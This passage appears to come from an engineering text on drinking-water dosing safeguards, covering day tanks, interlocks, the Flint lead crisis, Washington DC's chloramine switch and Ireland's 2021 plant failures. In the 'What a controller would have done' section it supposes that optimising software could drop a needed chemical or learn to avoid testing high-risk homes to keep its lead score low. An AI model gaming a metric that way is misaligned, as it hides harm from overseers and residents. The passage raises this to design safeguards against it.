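| Manual override | Caps the total | Caps the rate | Stops it, if manual mode cannot bypass it | Same condition | Same condition |

A day tank is a small tank that staff fill from the main store with about one day's supply. If every other safeguard fails, only the contents of the day tank can reach the water. The well in the earlier example needs 16.8 litres of solution a day, containing 3,360 grams of fluoride. The worst dose depends on how much water the fluoride mixes with. The table compares a day tank with a main store holding 30 days' supply, assuming all the contents enter the water.

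| Water the chemical mixes with | Day tank (mg/L) | 30-day store (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| One day's flow, 4,800 m³ | 0.7 | 21 |
| A storage tank of 1,000 m³ | 3.4 | 101 |
| One hour's flow, 200 m³ | 17 | 504 |
| A stretch of pipe, 10 m³ | 336 | about 10,000 |

A day tank keeps the fluoride concentration well within the 4 mg/L limit only if the chemical mixes with at least 840 cubic metres of water before reaching the first customer. Injecting it ahead of a large, well-mixed storage tank would do that. In Mississippi, limiting the supply to one day's fluoride would have been much safer but still harmful. Plant A could pump at most 500 gallons a minute, so a day's fluoride at 1 mg/L was about 2.7 kilograms. If all of it had entered the reservoir, the concentration would have been 36 mg/L, a sixth of the estimated level and enough to cause nausea after a glass of water.

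Automatic refilling defeats the purpose of a day tank, because a transfer pump that tops it up whenever the level drops effectively connects the main chemical store to the water supply. Someone should refill the tank by hand once a day and record how much they added. At a well that is not in use, the tank should be empty and the dosing pump unplugged.

The next limit is the size of the pump. If the example well runs at between 50 and 200 cubic metres an hour, a pump with a maximum output of 0.875 litres an hour can deliver a quarter more than the well needs at full flow, and at the lowest flow it can dose no more than 3.5 mg/L. A larger pump bought for future growth would lose this protection. Pump size does little when the water has stopped, because even a slow pump can add too much chemical if it runs all night, as in the example.

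Sizing pumps tightly also suits fluoride better than chlorine. A week without fluoride harms nobody, but at Walkerton the chlorine dose might have had to more than quadruple to keep up with the manure in the water. A plant could use a small chlorine pump for ordinary days and a second one that starts only when an independent instrument shows that the chlorine residual has fallen. If both pumps together are not enough, the flow of water would stop.

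The most reliable flow interlock powers the dosing pump from the water pump's electrical circuit and adds a flow switch in case the water pump runs without delivering water. Its weak point is manual mode, as at Sandy. Cooper and Wikstrom suggested wiring the dosing pump so that, when the well is off, it can run only for as long as calibration takes. A button that someone has to keep pressed would serve the same purpose.

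The Utah Department of Environmental Quality has drafted a design rule that requires a second control against fluoride overfeed besides the one on the feed pump. The second control can be a day tank, a level sensor, a flow switch or SCADA control. These options are not equally strong, because if the SCADA system also sets the dose, one bad reading or faulty update could disable both controls. Sandy had a flow switch, so it would apparently have met such a rule.

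Requiring two sensors to agree protects against a false reading only if one fault cannot mislead both. Two pH probes on the same blocked sample line will give the same wrong reading. On the day of the Spencer incident, the authority that supplies the Boston area described its safeguards in MWRA (2007). It fed a dry chemical through machines that weigh it continuously, backed up by duplicate pH analysers reporting to a control room that was always staffed. The weight lost, multiplied by the chemical's strength and divided by the amount of water pumped, gives the actual dose without relying on any probe in the water. When this dose is inconsistent with the pH readings, the controller should stop adjusting the dose, return to a fixed safe one and call an operator.

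High-dose shutdown comes last because it acts only after an overdose has happened. If the analyser in the example is six minutes downstream of the injection point, 20 cubic metres of overdosed water will have entered the pipe before the reading rises. The shutdown therefore has to stop the water as well as the chemical. Its limit should be loose enough that small errors don't trip it. Washington State Department of Health's *Recommended Actions Following Fluoride Overfeed* (2018) advises leaving the system on at levels up to 4.0 mg/L while operators find and fix the fault, so a cut-off just above that would be reasonable for fluoride. Before a restart, the software should check whether the chemical tank lost weight while the water was off and, if it did, send the first water to waste.

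### Oldsmar, Florida, 2021

On 5 February 2021, the setting for sodium hydroxide at the treatment plant in Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change on his screen and reversed it at once, and nobody was harmed. The county sheriff said an intruder had made the change, and the incident became a standard example of an attack on a water supply. In 2023, the former city manager called it a non-event and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

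The physical limits would work the same way whichever account is correct, or if a learned controller had chosen the number. A pump that normally runs at half its capacity can only double the dose, not multiply it by 111, and a tank holding one day's supply would then run dry after 12 hours. A doubled dose of sodium hydroxide is still a serious error, so the plant would also need a shutdown triggered by a dedicated pH probe. The controller should also have rejected the entry, since no water the plant treats could need 111 times the usual dose.

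## Deciding what dosing must achieve: corrosion control in Flint

Small pumps, day tanks and high-dose shutdowns protect people from chemical overdoses, but they don't help when a plant leaves out a chemical it needs. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began supplying river water without a corrosion inhibitor, and for about 18 months lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The plant's instruments could not have shown this, because the water picked up the lead after it left the plant.

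### How lead gets into the water

Lead in tap water comes mostly from service lines, which connect buildings to the main, and from solder and brass fittings indoors. Some of it dissolves and some breaks off as particles, so one glass may contain hundreds of times more lead than the next. Laboratories report it in parts per billion (ppb), which for water is the same as micrograms per litre.

Over decades, minerals build up on the pipe wall and form a scale that separates the metal from the water. Plants strengthen this scale with orthophosphate, which reacts with dissolved lead to form minerals that barely dissolve, such as hydroxypyromorphite, Pb₅(PO₄)₃OH. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* cites studies in which 1 mg/L cut the lead dissolving from old lead pipes by more than 70%. Orthophosphate controls lead particles less reliably. In *Evaluation of Lead Release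 in a Simulated Lead-Free Premise Plumbing System*, it raised the share of samples below 10 ppb from 40% to 77%, but occasional spikes continued.

The scale lasts only while the water chemistry keeps it stable. Lead dissolves more easily at low pH, and orthophosphate generally works best at a pH between about 7.2 and 7.8. Chloride and sulphate matter most where lead touches copper, as at a soldered joint. The two metals act like a battery, and the lead corrodes to supply the current. Chloride helps carry the lead into the water, while sulphate tends to form a solid with it that stays on the pipe. Engineers therefore track the mass ratio of chloride to sulphate. Lead problems sometimes follow when it exceeds about 0.5.

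The choice of coagulant can change the ratio of chloride to sulphate. Suppose river water contains 10 mg/L of chloride and 25 mg/L of sulphate. Dosing 40 mg/L of alum, which is aluminium sulphate, adds about 19 mg/L of sulphate, so the ratio is 10 ÷ 44, or 0.23. An equivalent dose of ferric chloride adds about 14 mg/L of chloride, so the ratio is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Both chemicals might clear the water equally well, in which case a turbidity meter would not detect the difference in ratio.

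### Flint switches to the river

Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit for more than 45 years, and that water contained orthophosphate. In 2011 the governor, Rick Snyder, appointed the first of several emergency managers to run the nearly bankrupt city. They decided to use the Flint River until a new pipeline to Lake Huron was ready, and expected this to save about $5 million over two years. The city switched on 25 April 2014. Nobody added orthophosphate to the river water, which was also more corrosive than the lake water.

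The iron mains began to rust, turning some people's water orange. Dissolved iron also uses up chlorine, about 0.6 mg for each milligram of iron, so the chlorine residual fell in parts of the network. In August and September the city found faecal bacteria and told some residents to boil their water. It added more chlorine, which reacted with organic matter in the river water to form trihalomethanes, by-products that regulators limit because long exposure may cause cancer. Flint then exceeded that limit too. According to Pieper and colleagues, the operators responded by switching from a sulphate-based coagulant to a chloride-based one. The ratio of chloride to sulphate was 0.45 in Detroit's water and 2.04 in Flint's.

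In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding parts. The city let the company buy lake water from a neighbouring supplier but kept supplying everyone else with river water. The corrosion at the plant was an obvious reason to ask what the water was doing to the city's pipes, but nobody responsible for the supply did so.

LeeAnne Walters's water was orange and her children had rashes. In early 2015 a city employee found 104 ppb of lead in one sample from her house and 397 ppb in another. Officials blamed her plumbing, but Langkjær-Bain reports in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* that the pipes on her property were plastic. More detailed tests in April found between 217 and 13,200 ppb. Pieper and colleagues attribute this lead to rust and scale breaking off old lead and galvanized iron pipes.

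### The evidence officials dismissed

Miguel Del Toral, a regulations manager at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had recognised the danger by February 2015. In emails that Flint Water Study (2015), the website of a Virginia Tech research team, later published, he wrote that the rules required Flint to have corrosion control and that he had been asking what the city was using. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality first told the EPA that Flint had a corrosion control programme, then acknowledged in April that the city had no such treatment. When a June report by Del Toral setting out his concerns became public, a department spokesman called it the work of a "rogue employee" and told residents to relax.

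Walters also contacted Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech who had investigated lead in Washington. In August 2015 his team and local volunteers handed out 300 sampling kits and obtained 268 valid samples. Lead exceeded the federal action level of 15 ppb in 17% of the homes, and 10% had more than 26.8 ppb. Flint Water Study (2016) found that 10% of older homes still on Detroit's water had more than 4.1 ppb.

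In September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, reported that the share of young children with raised blood lead had roughly doubled since the switch, from 2.4% to 4.9%. The state first disputed her analysis but confirmed it on 1 October. The city went back to Detroit's water on 16 October.

The county also had an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, the pneumonia that *Legionella* causes. About 90 people fell ill in 2014 and 2015, and 12 died. The river water may have helped the bacteria, which grow well in warm water with iron and little chlorine. *Interactive Effects of Copper Pipe, Stagnation, Corrosion Control, and Disinfectant Residual* reported laboratory simulations in which all four factors in its title influenced how far *Legionella* numbers fell. But many patients had stayed in one hospital, so investigators still dispute how many infections came from the change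 of water and how many from the hospital's plumbing.

### How two samples changed the official result

Throughout this period the city reported that its lead levels were legal. Under the federal Lead and Copper Rule of 1991, a city tests taps in homes where lead is most likely, after the water has stood for at least six hours. It ranks the results from lowest to highest and finds the 90th percentile, which is the result whose rank is 0.9 times the number of samples. If that result exceeds 15 ppb, the city must inform the public and treat the water, and it may have to replace lead pipes.

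Flint collected 71 samples in the first half of 2015. The state told it to drop two, one of 104 ppb from Walters's house and one of 20 ppb from a business. The table shows the effect of dropping them.

| | All 71 samples | Without the 104 | Without the 104 and the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples above 15 ppb | 8 (11.3%) | 7 (10.0%) | 6 (8.7%) |
| Position of the 90th percentile | 63.9 | 63 | 62.1 |
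| Samples nearest that position | 63rd: 13 ppb; 64th: 18 ppb | 63rd: 13 ppb; 64th: 18 ppb | 62nd: 11 ppb; 63rd: 13 ppb |
| Result from the nearest sample | 18 ppb | 13 ppb | 11 ppb |
| Result that journalists calculated | Almost 19 ppb | 15.5 ppb | 12 ppb |

The city officially reported 11 ppb. The journalists' figures are slightly higher because they interpolated between neighbouring samples instead of taking the nearest one. The difference matters in the middle column, where only one high sample is removed. Removing either sample would have been enough to keep Flint within the limit, because the rule requires action only if more than 10% of samples exceed 15 ppb, and 7 out of 70 is exactly 10%. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) concluded that Flint would still have been over the limit because it used 15.5 ppb, the midpoint between 13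 and 18.

The state gave a reason for each exclusion in Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015). The rules exclude homes with water filters, such as Walters's, because a filter can make the result too low. They also exclude businesses, which do not count as homes. The department's director, Dan Wyant, denied that anyone had dropped the samples on purpose and said the laboratory automatically rejects tests that do not meet the protocol. Elin Betanzo, a former EPA water official, replied that any high result should count, even from a site that should not have been in the sample. An EPA official had already told the state in February that high results from Flint had to go into the calculation.

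The state's reasons are weak even if nobody intended to mislead. The rule against filters exists to keep out falsely low results, so it makes little sense to use it to exclude the highest result in the set. The state also applied the rules inconsistently. At least half the samples should have come from homes with lead service lines, but Pieper and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 did, so strict enforcement would have invalidated the whole survey. In the 2014 round, the figure was 9 of the 96 homes they could locate, or about 9% (the paper prints 13%).

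The choice of homes probably mattered far more than the two exclusions. Pieper and colleagues drew groups of 30 homes from their August 2015 results and varied the share of each group that had lead service lines.

| Homes with lead service lines | Average 90th percentile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2 ppb |
| Half, the legal minimum | 31.2 ppb |
| All | 68.4 ppb |

The sampling instructions and bottles may also have lowered the results. Residents were told to run the tap for five minutes before letting the water stand, which clears out water that has been in contact with lead. The bottles had narrow necks, so people had to fill them slowly, which dislodges fewer particles. The evidence on flushing is mixed. A Chicago study that Del Toral co-wrote found lower lead at most sites after flushing, but the difference was not statistically significant. When New York's schools stopped flushing taps before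 tests, nine times as many outlets exceeded 15 ppb, although those results covered only a third of the city.

Even a correct 90th percentile doesn't show how high lead levels are in the worst homes. If the sample from Walters's house had contained 13,200 ppb instead of 104, the 90th percentile would have been the same.

### Who was responsible

The state department had advised Flint that it could test the new water for two six-month periods before deciding whether it needed corrosion control. The department had misread the federal rule, which required a city of that size to keep its treatment in place. Its advice also meant testing the effects of water without corrosion control in residents' homes.

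Snyder appointed a five-member task force to investigate. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force's *Final Report* (2016) placed primary responsibility on the state department and also blamed the emergency managers. WBCK's *Flint Water Task Force Report* lists further findings, including that the treatment plant was not ready for full-time use and that city staff had failed to sample high-risk homes, partly because they followed wrong advice from the state. Underinvestment in the pipes made matters worse. The task force also criticised the EPA, which had known of the problem for months, for failing to use its authority properly before January 2016 (SBAM's *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government*). It called the crisis a clear case of environmental injustice, since Flint is poor, most of its residents are Black, and the state had taken control from their elected officials.

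In its defence, the city pointed out in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its 90th percentile lead level had never exceeded 15 ppb, although it later admitted in its 2015 water quality report that some sampling sites had not qualified as high-risk. Snyder described the crisis as a failure of local, state and federal government, but the task force rejected the implication that all three were equally to blame (Bridge Michigan). It accepted that his office had relied on incorrect information from state agencies, but noted that the office had continued to do so "despite mounting evidence" from outside experts and residents (Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016)). Prosecutors charged 15 people but obtained only one conviction, for which the sentence was a year's probation.

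### How much lead people drank

Later research found that Flint's children had been exposed to lead well before 2014. *Study examines blood lead levels of Flint children* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports on 15,817 blood samples from 2006 to 2016. Blood lead levels had been nearly three times higher almost a decade before the crisis, and they fell steadily except for two rises, one of them in 2014–15. This is consistent with Hanna-Attisha's finding, since a rise while the city used river water is still harm, even if levels had been higher years earlier.

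Members of the Virginia Tech team also estimated past lead levels from sewage sludge, which collects lead from the whole city's water. Their estimates suggested that lead peaked for only a few months after the switch, then fell to levels that were still worrying. They also concluded that a much worse release had occurred in mid-2011, when Flint was still using Detroit's water (IWA). Flint's official 90th percentile for 2011 was 0 ppb, so either some of the lead in the sludge came from other sources or the official test missed the 2011 release entirely. The second explanation is plausible, given how the city chose which homes to test.

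### Slow recovery, and the rules in 2026

Restoring the scale took much longer than damaging it. Although Flint had added no orthophosphate for more than 15 months, 99% of the first samples drawn from taps in August 2015 contained phosphate, apparently from old scale that was breaking down. In December 2015 the city began adding extra orthophosphate to Detroit's water, roughly tripling the dose. The 90th percentile lead level in the 156 homes that Pieper and colleagues tested repeatedly was as follows:

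| Date | 90th percentile | Months since the return to Detroit's water |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 28.0 ppb | – |
| March 2016 | 22.4 ppb | 5 |
| July 2016 | 13.6 ppb | 9 |
| November 2016 | 8.4 ppb | 13 |

In the March sampling round, one home still had 2,253 ppb of lead. Flint has met the federal lead limit since July 2016. *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance*, a release from the state's environment agency (EGLE), gives a 90th percentile of 6 ppb for the second half of 2025. That was 3 ppb higher than in the previous six months, partly because the sample included more businesses, so the choice of sites affects the result even when everyone follows the rules.

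Flint has also removed most of the source of the lead. In August 2026 the mayor announced that crews had inspected the last service line and that no active lead lines remained. Workers had dug at about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lead lines and capped 1,380 (WVPE's *End of the Line* (2026)). Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (2026) reports that residents are still receiving money from a settlement of more than $600 million and that many still distrust the water.

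In 2024 the EPA tightened the federal rule, which will lower the action level for lead from 15 to 10 ppb and give most utilities three years to prepare and then ten years to replace their lead pipes. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, challenged the rule in court. It argues that the EPA cannot regulate the part of a pipe on private land and that there are too few workers to meet the deadline. The Trump administration defended the rule in February 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes*, 2026). The EPA issued final guidance for utilities on 21 August over environmental groups' objections (Willson, *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*, 2026), and the court scheduled a hearing for 30 September (NRDC, *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule*, 2026). The federal action level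 remains 15 ppb until the new one takes effect, while Michigan has applied 12 ppb since 2025.

The EPA justified replacing lead pipes partly on the grounds that the old approach of chemical treatment and monitoring had "failed to prevent system-wide lead contamination". Removing the pipes also makes the plant's job easier, because less lead can dissolve into the water after a dosing mistake, though solder and brass will still contain some.

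### Washington, DC, 2000 to 2004

Washington, D.C., had the same kind of problem earlier, though it had not changed its water source or tried to save money. In November 2000 its supplier switched from free chlorine to chloramine, which is chlorine combined with ammonia, to comply with new limits on disinfection by-products. Chloramine forms fewer of these by-products, so the switch served that purpose.

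The switch from free chlorine to chloramine also removed an unplanned protection. Free chlorine, a strong oxidant, had turned the surface of the lead pipes into lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant and could not maintain that scale, so the lead changed to a more soluble form and entered the water. Pieper and colleagues report that hundreds of children had blood lead above the official level of concern at the time. Mother Jones' *A Brand New Look at Lead Contamination in Flint* (2019), using the sludge method, argues that Washington's contamination was far worse than Flint's and lasted four years.

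The utility responded with filters, advice to run the tap for ten minutes, faster pipe replacement and, from 2004, orthophosphate. It replaced the public part of each lead line and offered to replace the homeowner's part at cost. *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004* states that replacing only the public part reduces lead in proportion to the length removed. That is too optimistic if the new copper pipe touches the remaining lead, because the joint can then corrode like the soldered joints in Flint.

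### What a controller would have done

Operators in both cities met the goals they were working on and harmed something they were not measuring.

| Change | Intended benefit | Effect in the pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Flint: river instead of lake water | Save about $5 million | No inhibitor; more corrosive water |
| Flint: more chlorine | Kill bacteria | More by-products |
| Flint: chloride-based coagulant | Reduce by-products | More lead from joints |
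| Washington: chloramine | Reduce by-products | Loss of the lead dioxide scale |

Software would probably have left out orthophosphate too. A controller rewarded for low turbidity, enough chlorine, few by-products and low chemical costs would have scored best with a dose of zero, because orthophosphate would have raised costs without improving the other scores.

Adding the lead results to the goals would not have fixed this. The results arrived twice a year, and both rounds taken while the city used river water passed, with 90th percentiles of 6 and 11 ppb. A program rewarded for a low 90th percentile, and allowed to suggest which homes to test, could learn to avoid homes with lead service lines instead of treating the water.

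Training a model on past records would not have helped either, because Detroit's water had always contained orthophosphate. If the dose never varied, routine data cleaning like that at Drayton Valley might have removed the dose from the model's inputs.

A designer should therefore treat corrosion control as a requirement that no saving can outweigh. The plant needs a minimum orthophosphate dose, an allowed pH range, a maximum ratio of chloride to sulphate, and an alarm that sounds if the orthophosphate tank stops losing weight while water is flowing. Corrosion specialists should set these limits for the town's own pipes, because orthophosphate, the standard remedy, sometimes fails. *Zinc Orthophosphate Can Reduce Nitrate-Induced Corrosion of Lead Solder* describes a utility whose 90th percentile lead level exceeded 15 ppb in 14 of 22 sampling rounds despite orthophosphate treatment. Adding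 zinc cut this to 3 of 10 rounds, which is still a poor result.

The software should also be unable to change the source, disinfectant or type of coagulant. Before people make such a change, they should run the new water for several months through old pipes dug up from the town and measure the lead that comes out. If Flint had done this, it could have found the problem before anyone drank the water.

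Once the water is in use, iron and chlorine readings from the pipe network can give an earlier warning than lead samples. They can't fully replace lead samples, because lead and iron were only moderately correlated (0.40) in Flint's first-draw samples. If the water turns rusty and the chlorine residual falls, staff should test for lead at once in homes chosen by someone outside the utility. A controller that can respond only by adding chlorine will hide the falling residual, which is one of the few signs of corrosion that plant staff can observe.

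## Alarms and automatic shutdown: the Irish failures of 2021

Instruments at Flint's plant could not detect lead in the pipes, but those at two Irish plants detected faults within minutes in August 2021. Unsafe water still went out, and nobody warned the roughly 900,000 people who might have drunk it. Gorey, in County Wexford, went nearly four days with almost no chlorine. Ballymore Eustace, which supplies much of Dublin, lost its coagulant dose for an evening. In December a third plant, Vartry, shut down automatically as intended, but thousands of its customers still had to boil their water. The national utility, Irish Water (now Uisce Éireann), was responsible for all three plants, with local councils operating the first two and Veolia the third.

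### Gorey, 19 to 26 August 2021

The Creagh plant serves about 7,200 people in Gorey with water from the River Bann. The power failed for about half an hour after 8 p.m. on 19 August, and the chlorine pumps did not recover. In Wexford County Council's *Report on Events leading to the Water Quality Incident* (2022), consultants hired by the council reconstructed the following days from SCADA data and daily record sheets.

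| Day | Chlorine at the plant (mg/L) | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 19 August | 1.14 in the morning; almost none from the evening | Nobody noticed the power cut |
| Friday 20 | About 0.05 | The operator left the chlorine boxes on his sheet blank |
| Saturday 21 | About 0.05 | He walked round the plant but filled in no sheet |
| Sunday 22 | 0.05 to 0.06 | He recorded the readings and blamed the sampling pump |
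| Monday 23 | 0 to 0.08 at 8 a.m.; rising from about 3 p.m. | He accepted that the readings were real, and staff ran the pumps manually |
| Tuesday 24 | Restored at the dosing point | A contractor found damage to all three pumps |

On Sunday the operator saw the third pump running and assumed that it was adding enough chlorine, but its suction hose was cracked. The level in the day tank, which should have been falling every day, would have shown whether the pump was adding enough. Irish Water's written procedures required staff to check that level.

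Heavy rain made the river cloudy that weekend, and the filters also performed badly. *Site Visit Report* (Devaney, 2021), an audit for Ireland's EPA, lists several faults. Irish Water said that an automatic coagulant doser using a streaming current monitor had failed to adjust the dose. The turbidity reading from one of the two river intakes had frozen on the SCADA screen. A valve on the flotation unit had also stuck open after a backwash, so the doser may not have been the main cause. The contractor noted that the power had failed during a backwash. If that was the power cut on 19 August, a single event damaged both barriers.

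Senior staff learned of the failure on 26 August, after a second resident complained of illness. The health service eventually counted 52 infections in 46 people. Most of the early cases involved toxin-producing *E. coli*, the group that includes the Walkerton strain. The health service called the link to the water probable, but no laboratory tested the water for bacteria while the chlorine was off. Gorey's compliance samples for 2020 and 2021 all passed, because none was due during that period.

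### Why the alarms brought nobody to the plant

Each alarm in the SCADA system had a priority. High-priority alarms sent text messages at any hour, medium-priority alarms sent them only between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and low-priority alarms sent only an email. Low chlorine had a low priority and high chlorine a high one, so the only text about chlorine on the first evening warned of too much. Staff also received texts about power failures at other sites, but Creagh had no alarm for its own power supply.

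At 6.38 p.m. on Saturday, a high-priority alarm went off for cloudy water leaving the flotation unit. The system was set to text five people in turn, repeating an unanswered alarm until it had sent 20 messages over 2 hours 40 minutes. Nobody answered. The district engineer was on leave, and nobody had redirected his alarms. The operator later said he had thought backwashing was causing the high turbidity.

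The plant had sent 2,449 texts in the first nine months of 2021, about nine a day, 469 of them outside working hours. The consultants concluded that the overload could lead staff to ignore alarms, which is plausible. They also blamed Irish Water for halving the number of maintenance visits. The council had an interest in that finding, as did the contractor who had warned in February that the visits were too far apart. Even so, the old schedule would have included a service visit in the two months before the pumps failed.

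Devaney also found a rule in the plant's alarm list that would shut down the chlorine system on a critical alarm but leave water flowing to the town. There is no evidence that the rule was triggered in August, and the operators had disabled it by 13 September. The rule would have been reasonable protection against an overdose, but dangerous if the alarm was for too little chlorine.

### Ballymore Eustace, 20 August 2021

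Ballymore Eustace, Ireland's largest treatment plant, serves about 877,000 consumers and has operators on duty at all hours. According to *Site Visit Report* (Loughnane, 2021), an alarm reported a fault in the alum flow at 8.30 p.m. The operator quickly switched to the standby pump, which then also filled with air. No mechanical fitter was available that evening, and staff did not restore the normal dose until about midnight.

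Floc had meanwhile carried over into 16 filters. Filter turbidity rose above 0.3 NTU from about 11 p.m. and reached at least 1 NTU in all 16. The plant lost its barrier against *Cryptosporidium* for up to 10 hours, and chlorine in the treated water was too low for up to 6 hours. The coagulant dose had dropped by only 20%, although the pumps also failed several times, so the shortfall may have been larger. Before letting software vary a coagulant dose within a fixed range, operators should check that the plant can tolerate the lowest dose in that range.

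The alarm worked and staff fixed the fault, but they treated it only as a repair. The plant had no written procedure for incidents, and its operators did not know the significance of 0.3 NTU. The plant's managers learned of the failure on Monday but did not report it. Irish Water found out on 31 August, while investigating a sludge discharge, and told the EPA and the health service the next day, 12 days after the failure. The health service said it would have recommended a boil water notice. By 9 September it had seen no significant rise in illness, though *Cryptosporidium* infections take longer to appear.

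The inspectors then discovered two further unreported incidents in the plant's data. At their request, Irish Water reviewed the chlorine records and found that the level had fallen below 0.2 mg/L six times in less than four weeks. EPA's *The protection of public health is of paramount importance* (2021) blamed an "abject failure" of management at both plants.

### Vartry, 6 December 2021

Vartry's new plant had been running continuously for five weeks and had nobody on site at night. *Site Visit Report* (Loughnane, 2021) describes how an airlock stopped the chlorine pump. The plant shut down automatically at 12.36 a.m., when the chlorine residual reached 0.7 mg/L, and no undisinfected water left it. A text went to Veolia's staff, but nobody responded for about four hours.

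The pumps supplying the public from the plant's covered reservoir kept running until 4.20 a.m., when the water level became too low. Nobody had cleaned this reservoir since it opened in 2006, and the falling water picked up sediment. Staff restarted the plant at 4.25 a.m., but water quality was worst later, when chlorine fell to 0.1 mg/L at 6.20 and turbidity rose to 4.11 NTU at 7.05. Irish Water told 17,497 people to boil their water until 10 December. Most of the 200,000 people supplied by Vartry did not need the notice, because their water receives more chlorine further along the network.

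### Setting the limit and the delay

The alarm limit for chlorine should come from the required CT:

effective contact time = tank volume × baffling factor ÷ flow

minimum residual = required CT ÷ effective contact time

Irish Water used a baffling factor of 0.35 at Ballymore Eustace to allow for water that takes a short cut through the tank. It calculated that the plant needed a CT of 29.25 mg·min/L for the coldest water, or 23.4 above 5 °C, but achieved 22.17 in normal operation. If the 22.17 assumed the plant's target residual of 0.66 mg/L, the effective contact time was about 34 minutes.

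| Residual (mg/L) | CT (mg·min/L) | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 29.25 | Required in the coldest water |
| 0.70 | 23.4 | Required above 5 °C |
| 0.66 | 22.2 | The plant's target |
| 0.45 | 15 | The World Health Organization's general minimum |
| 0.40 | 13.4 | Low alarm |
| 0.30 | 10.1 | Second low alarm |

On this assumption, even the first alarm would sound only after the CT had fallen below the general minimum. Gorey's alarm had the same fault on a smaller scale, because the tank needed 0.85 mg/L and the alarm was set at 0.7 mg/L.

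The minimum also changes with the flow. If Gorey's flow rose by a quarter, the water would spend a fifth less time in the tank and need 1.06 mg/L. A fixed limit must therefore assume the highest flow and the coldest water. Irish Water's *Top 26 Water Treatment Plants* (2021), a review after the August failures, lists four plants that recalculate the limit continuously. Where machine-learning software controls the flow, a separate device should do this calculation, because the software could otherwise shorten the contact time without the limit rising.

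Staff need a warning before the residual reaches the minimum. Suppose Gorey's tank is well mixed and holds two hours' flow, and dosing stops with the residual at 1.14 mg/L. The residual falls to 1.0 mg/L after about 16 minutes and to the minimum of 0.85 after 35. An alarm at 0.7 would sound 23 minutes after the water had become inadequately disinfected. A warning at 1.0 would give staff about 20 minutes, which is too short to drive to the plant and repair a pump, so an automatic device also has to shut the plant down at the minimum.

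A delay prevents a passing air bubble from setting off the alarm. After the incident, Irish Water set Gorey's filter alarms to sound after 15 minutes above 0.25 NTU or 2 minutes above 0.5, so higher turbidity triggers the alarm sooner. The delay plus the valve's closing time must be shorter than the time water takes to travel from the instrument to the first customer. At Gorey's flow of 120 cubic metres an hour, 4 cubic metres pass in 2 minutes and 40 in 20 minutes. Devaney criticised a 20-minute delay on the high-chlorine alarm for this reason. The timer should also add up the time above the limit over the past hour. If it restarts whenever the reading dips, a filter that hovers around the limit may never trigger the alarm.

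### Checking whether the reading is real

Most of the faulty readings in the Irish cases are ones that simple software could detect.

| Fault | Irish example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen value | River turbidity at Gorey | Flag a reading that has not changed at all for 30 minutes; compare the two intakes |
| Top of the range | Gorey's filter meters probably could not read above 2 NTU | Treat the maximum as a broken limit, not a measurement |
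| Missing reagent | Vartry's fluoride analyser fell to zero | Measure the reagent level |
| No water in the sample line | A turbidity monitor at Enniscorthy, County Wexford | Put a flow switch on the sample line |
| Shared sample line | Gorey's two monitors for verifying chlorine | Give each its own pump and pipe |

When a false zero reading set off the low-fluoride alarm at Vartry on 10 December, the operator switched the dosing pump to manual, which overdosed the water for about an hour. The operator at Gorey made the opposite mistake and dismissed a true reading. A sensible rule is to treat a bad reading as real until someone has tested the water with a hand-held kit, which takes only minutes.

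Several independent instruments can also reduce false shutdowns, depending on how many must agree to trigger one. Suppose each chlorine analyser gives a false low reading on 1% of days and misses 1% of real chlorine losses.

| The plant stops when | False stops | Genuine losses missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only analyser reads low | 4 a year | 1% |
| Either of two reads low | 7 a year | 0.01% |
| Both of two read low | 1 in 27 years | 2% |
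| Two of three read low | 1 in 9 years | 0.03% |

Gorey had three analysers, but the two on the tank's outlet shared a sampling pump with a fault that was not repaired until 27 August. Under a two-of-three rule, that single fault could have overridden the third analyser.

### Who answers, and by when

After the December shutdown, Veolia set up a list of nine or ten staff, one of whom must reply to each alarm. That would have helped at Gorey but not at Ballymore Eustace, where the operator reacted at once. An alarm therefore needs one deadline for a reply and another for restoring safe water. At Ballymore Eustace, turbidity first rose to a high level two and a half hours after the alum alarm, so an instruction to close the affected filters if the dose was not back to normal by 9.30 p.m. would have left ample time to close them. The same instruction should name the person who then telephones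 the health service. An alarm should never expire while the fault continues, and the list should have no gaps when staff go on leave.

The response at Enniscorthy was better, but it had limits. Doyle (2022), in *Site Visit Report*, describes how turbidity passed 0.3 NTU on the evening of Friday 20 May 2022. The caretaker went to the plant, which shut for four hours while staff washed the filters, and the health service was told the same day. The plant later stopped automatically on low chlorine, as designed. But it had no automatic stop for high turbidity, which stayed above the limit from Saturday into Monday while the plant supplied the town. The boil water notice came on Monday, after a laboratory found *Cryptosporidium*. The EPA's inspectors judged the response suitable, but an automatic stop for high turbidity would have kept much of that water from the public.

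### What a stop costs

If nobody meets the deadlines, the default should be to stop the flow of water, as the Walkerton Inquiry recommended for such cases in Ontario. Stopping the flow also carries risks, because dirty water can leak into the mains when the pressure falls. Ireland's pipes have many openings, and 36% of its treated water leaked out in 2024, according to the EPA's *Drinking Water Quality in Public Supplies 2025*. Hospitals and fire crews also run short of water, and refilling empty pipes can trap air and stir up sediment.

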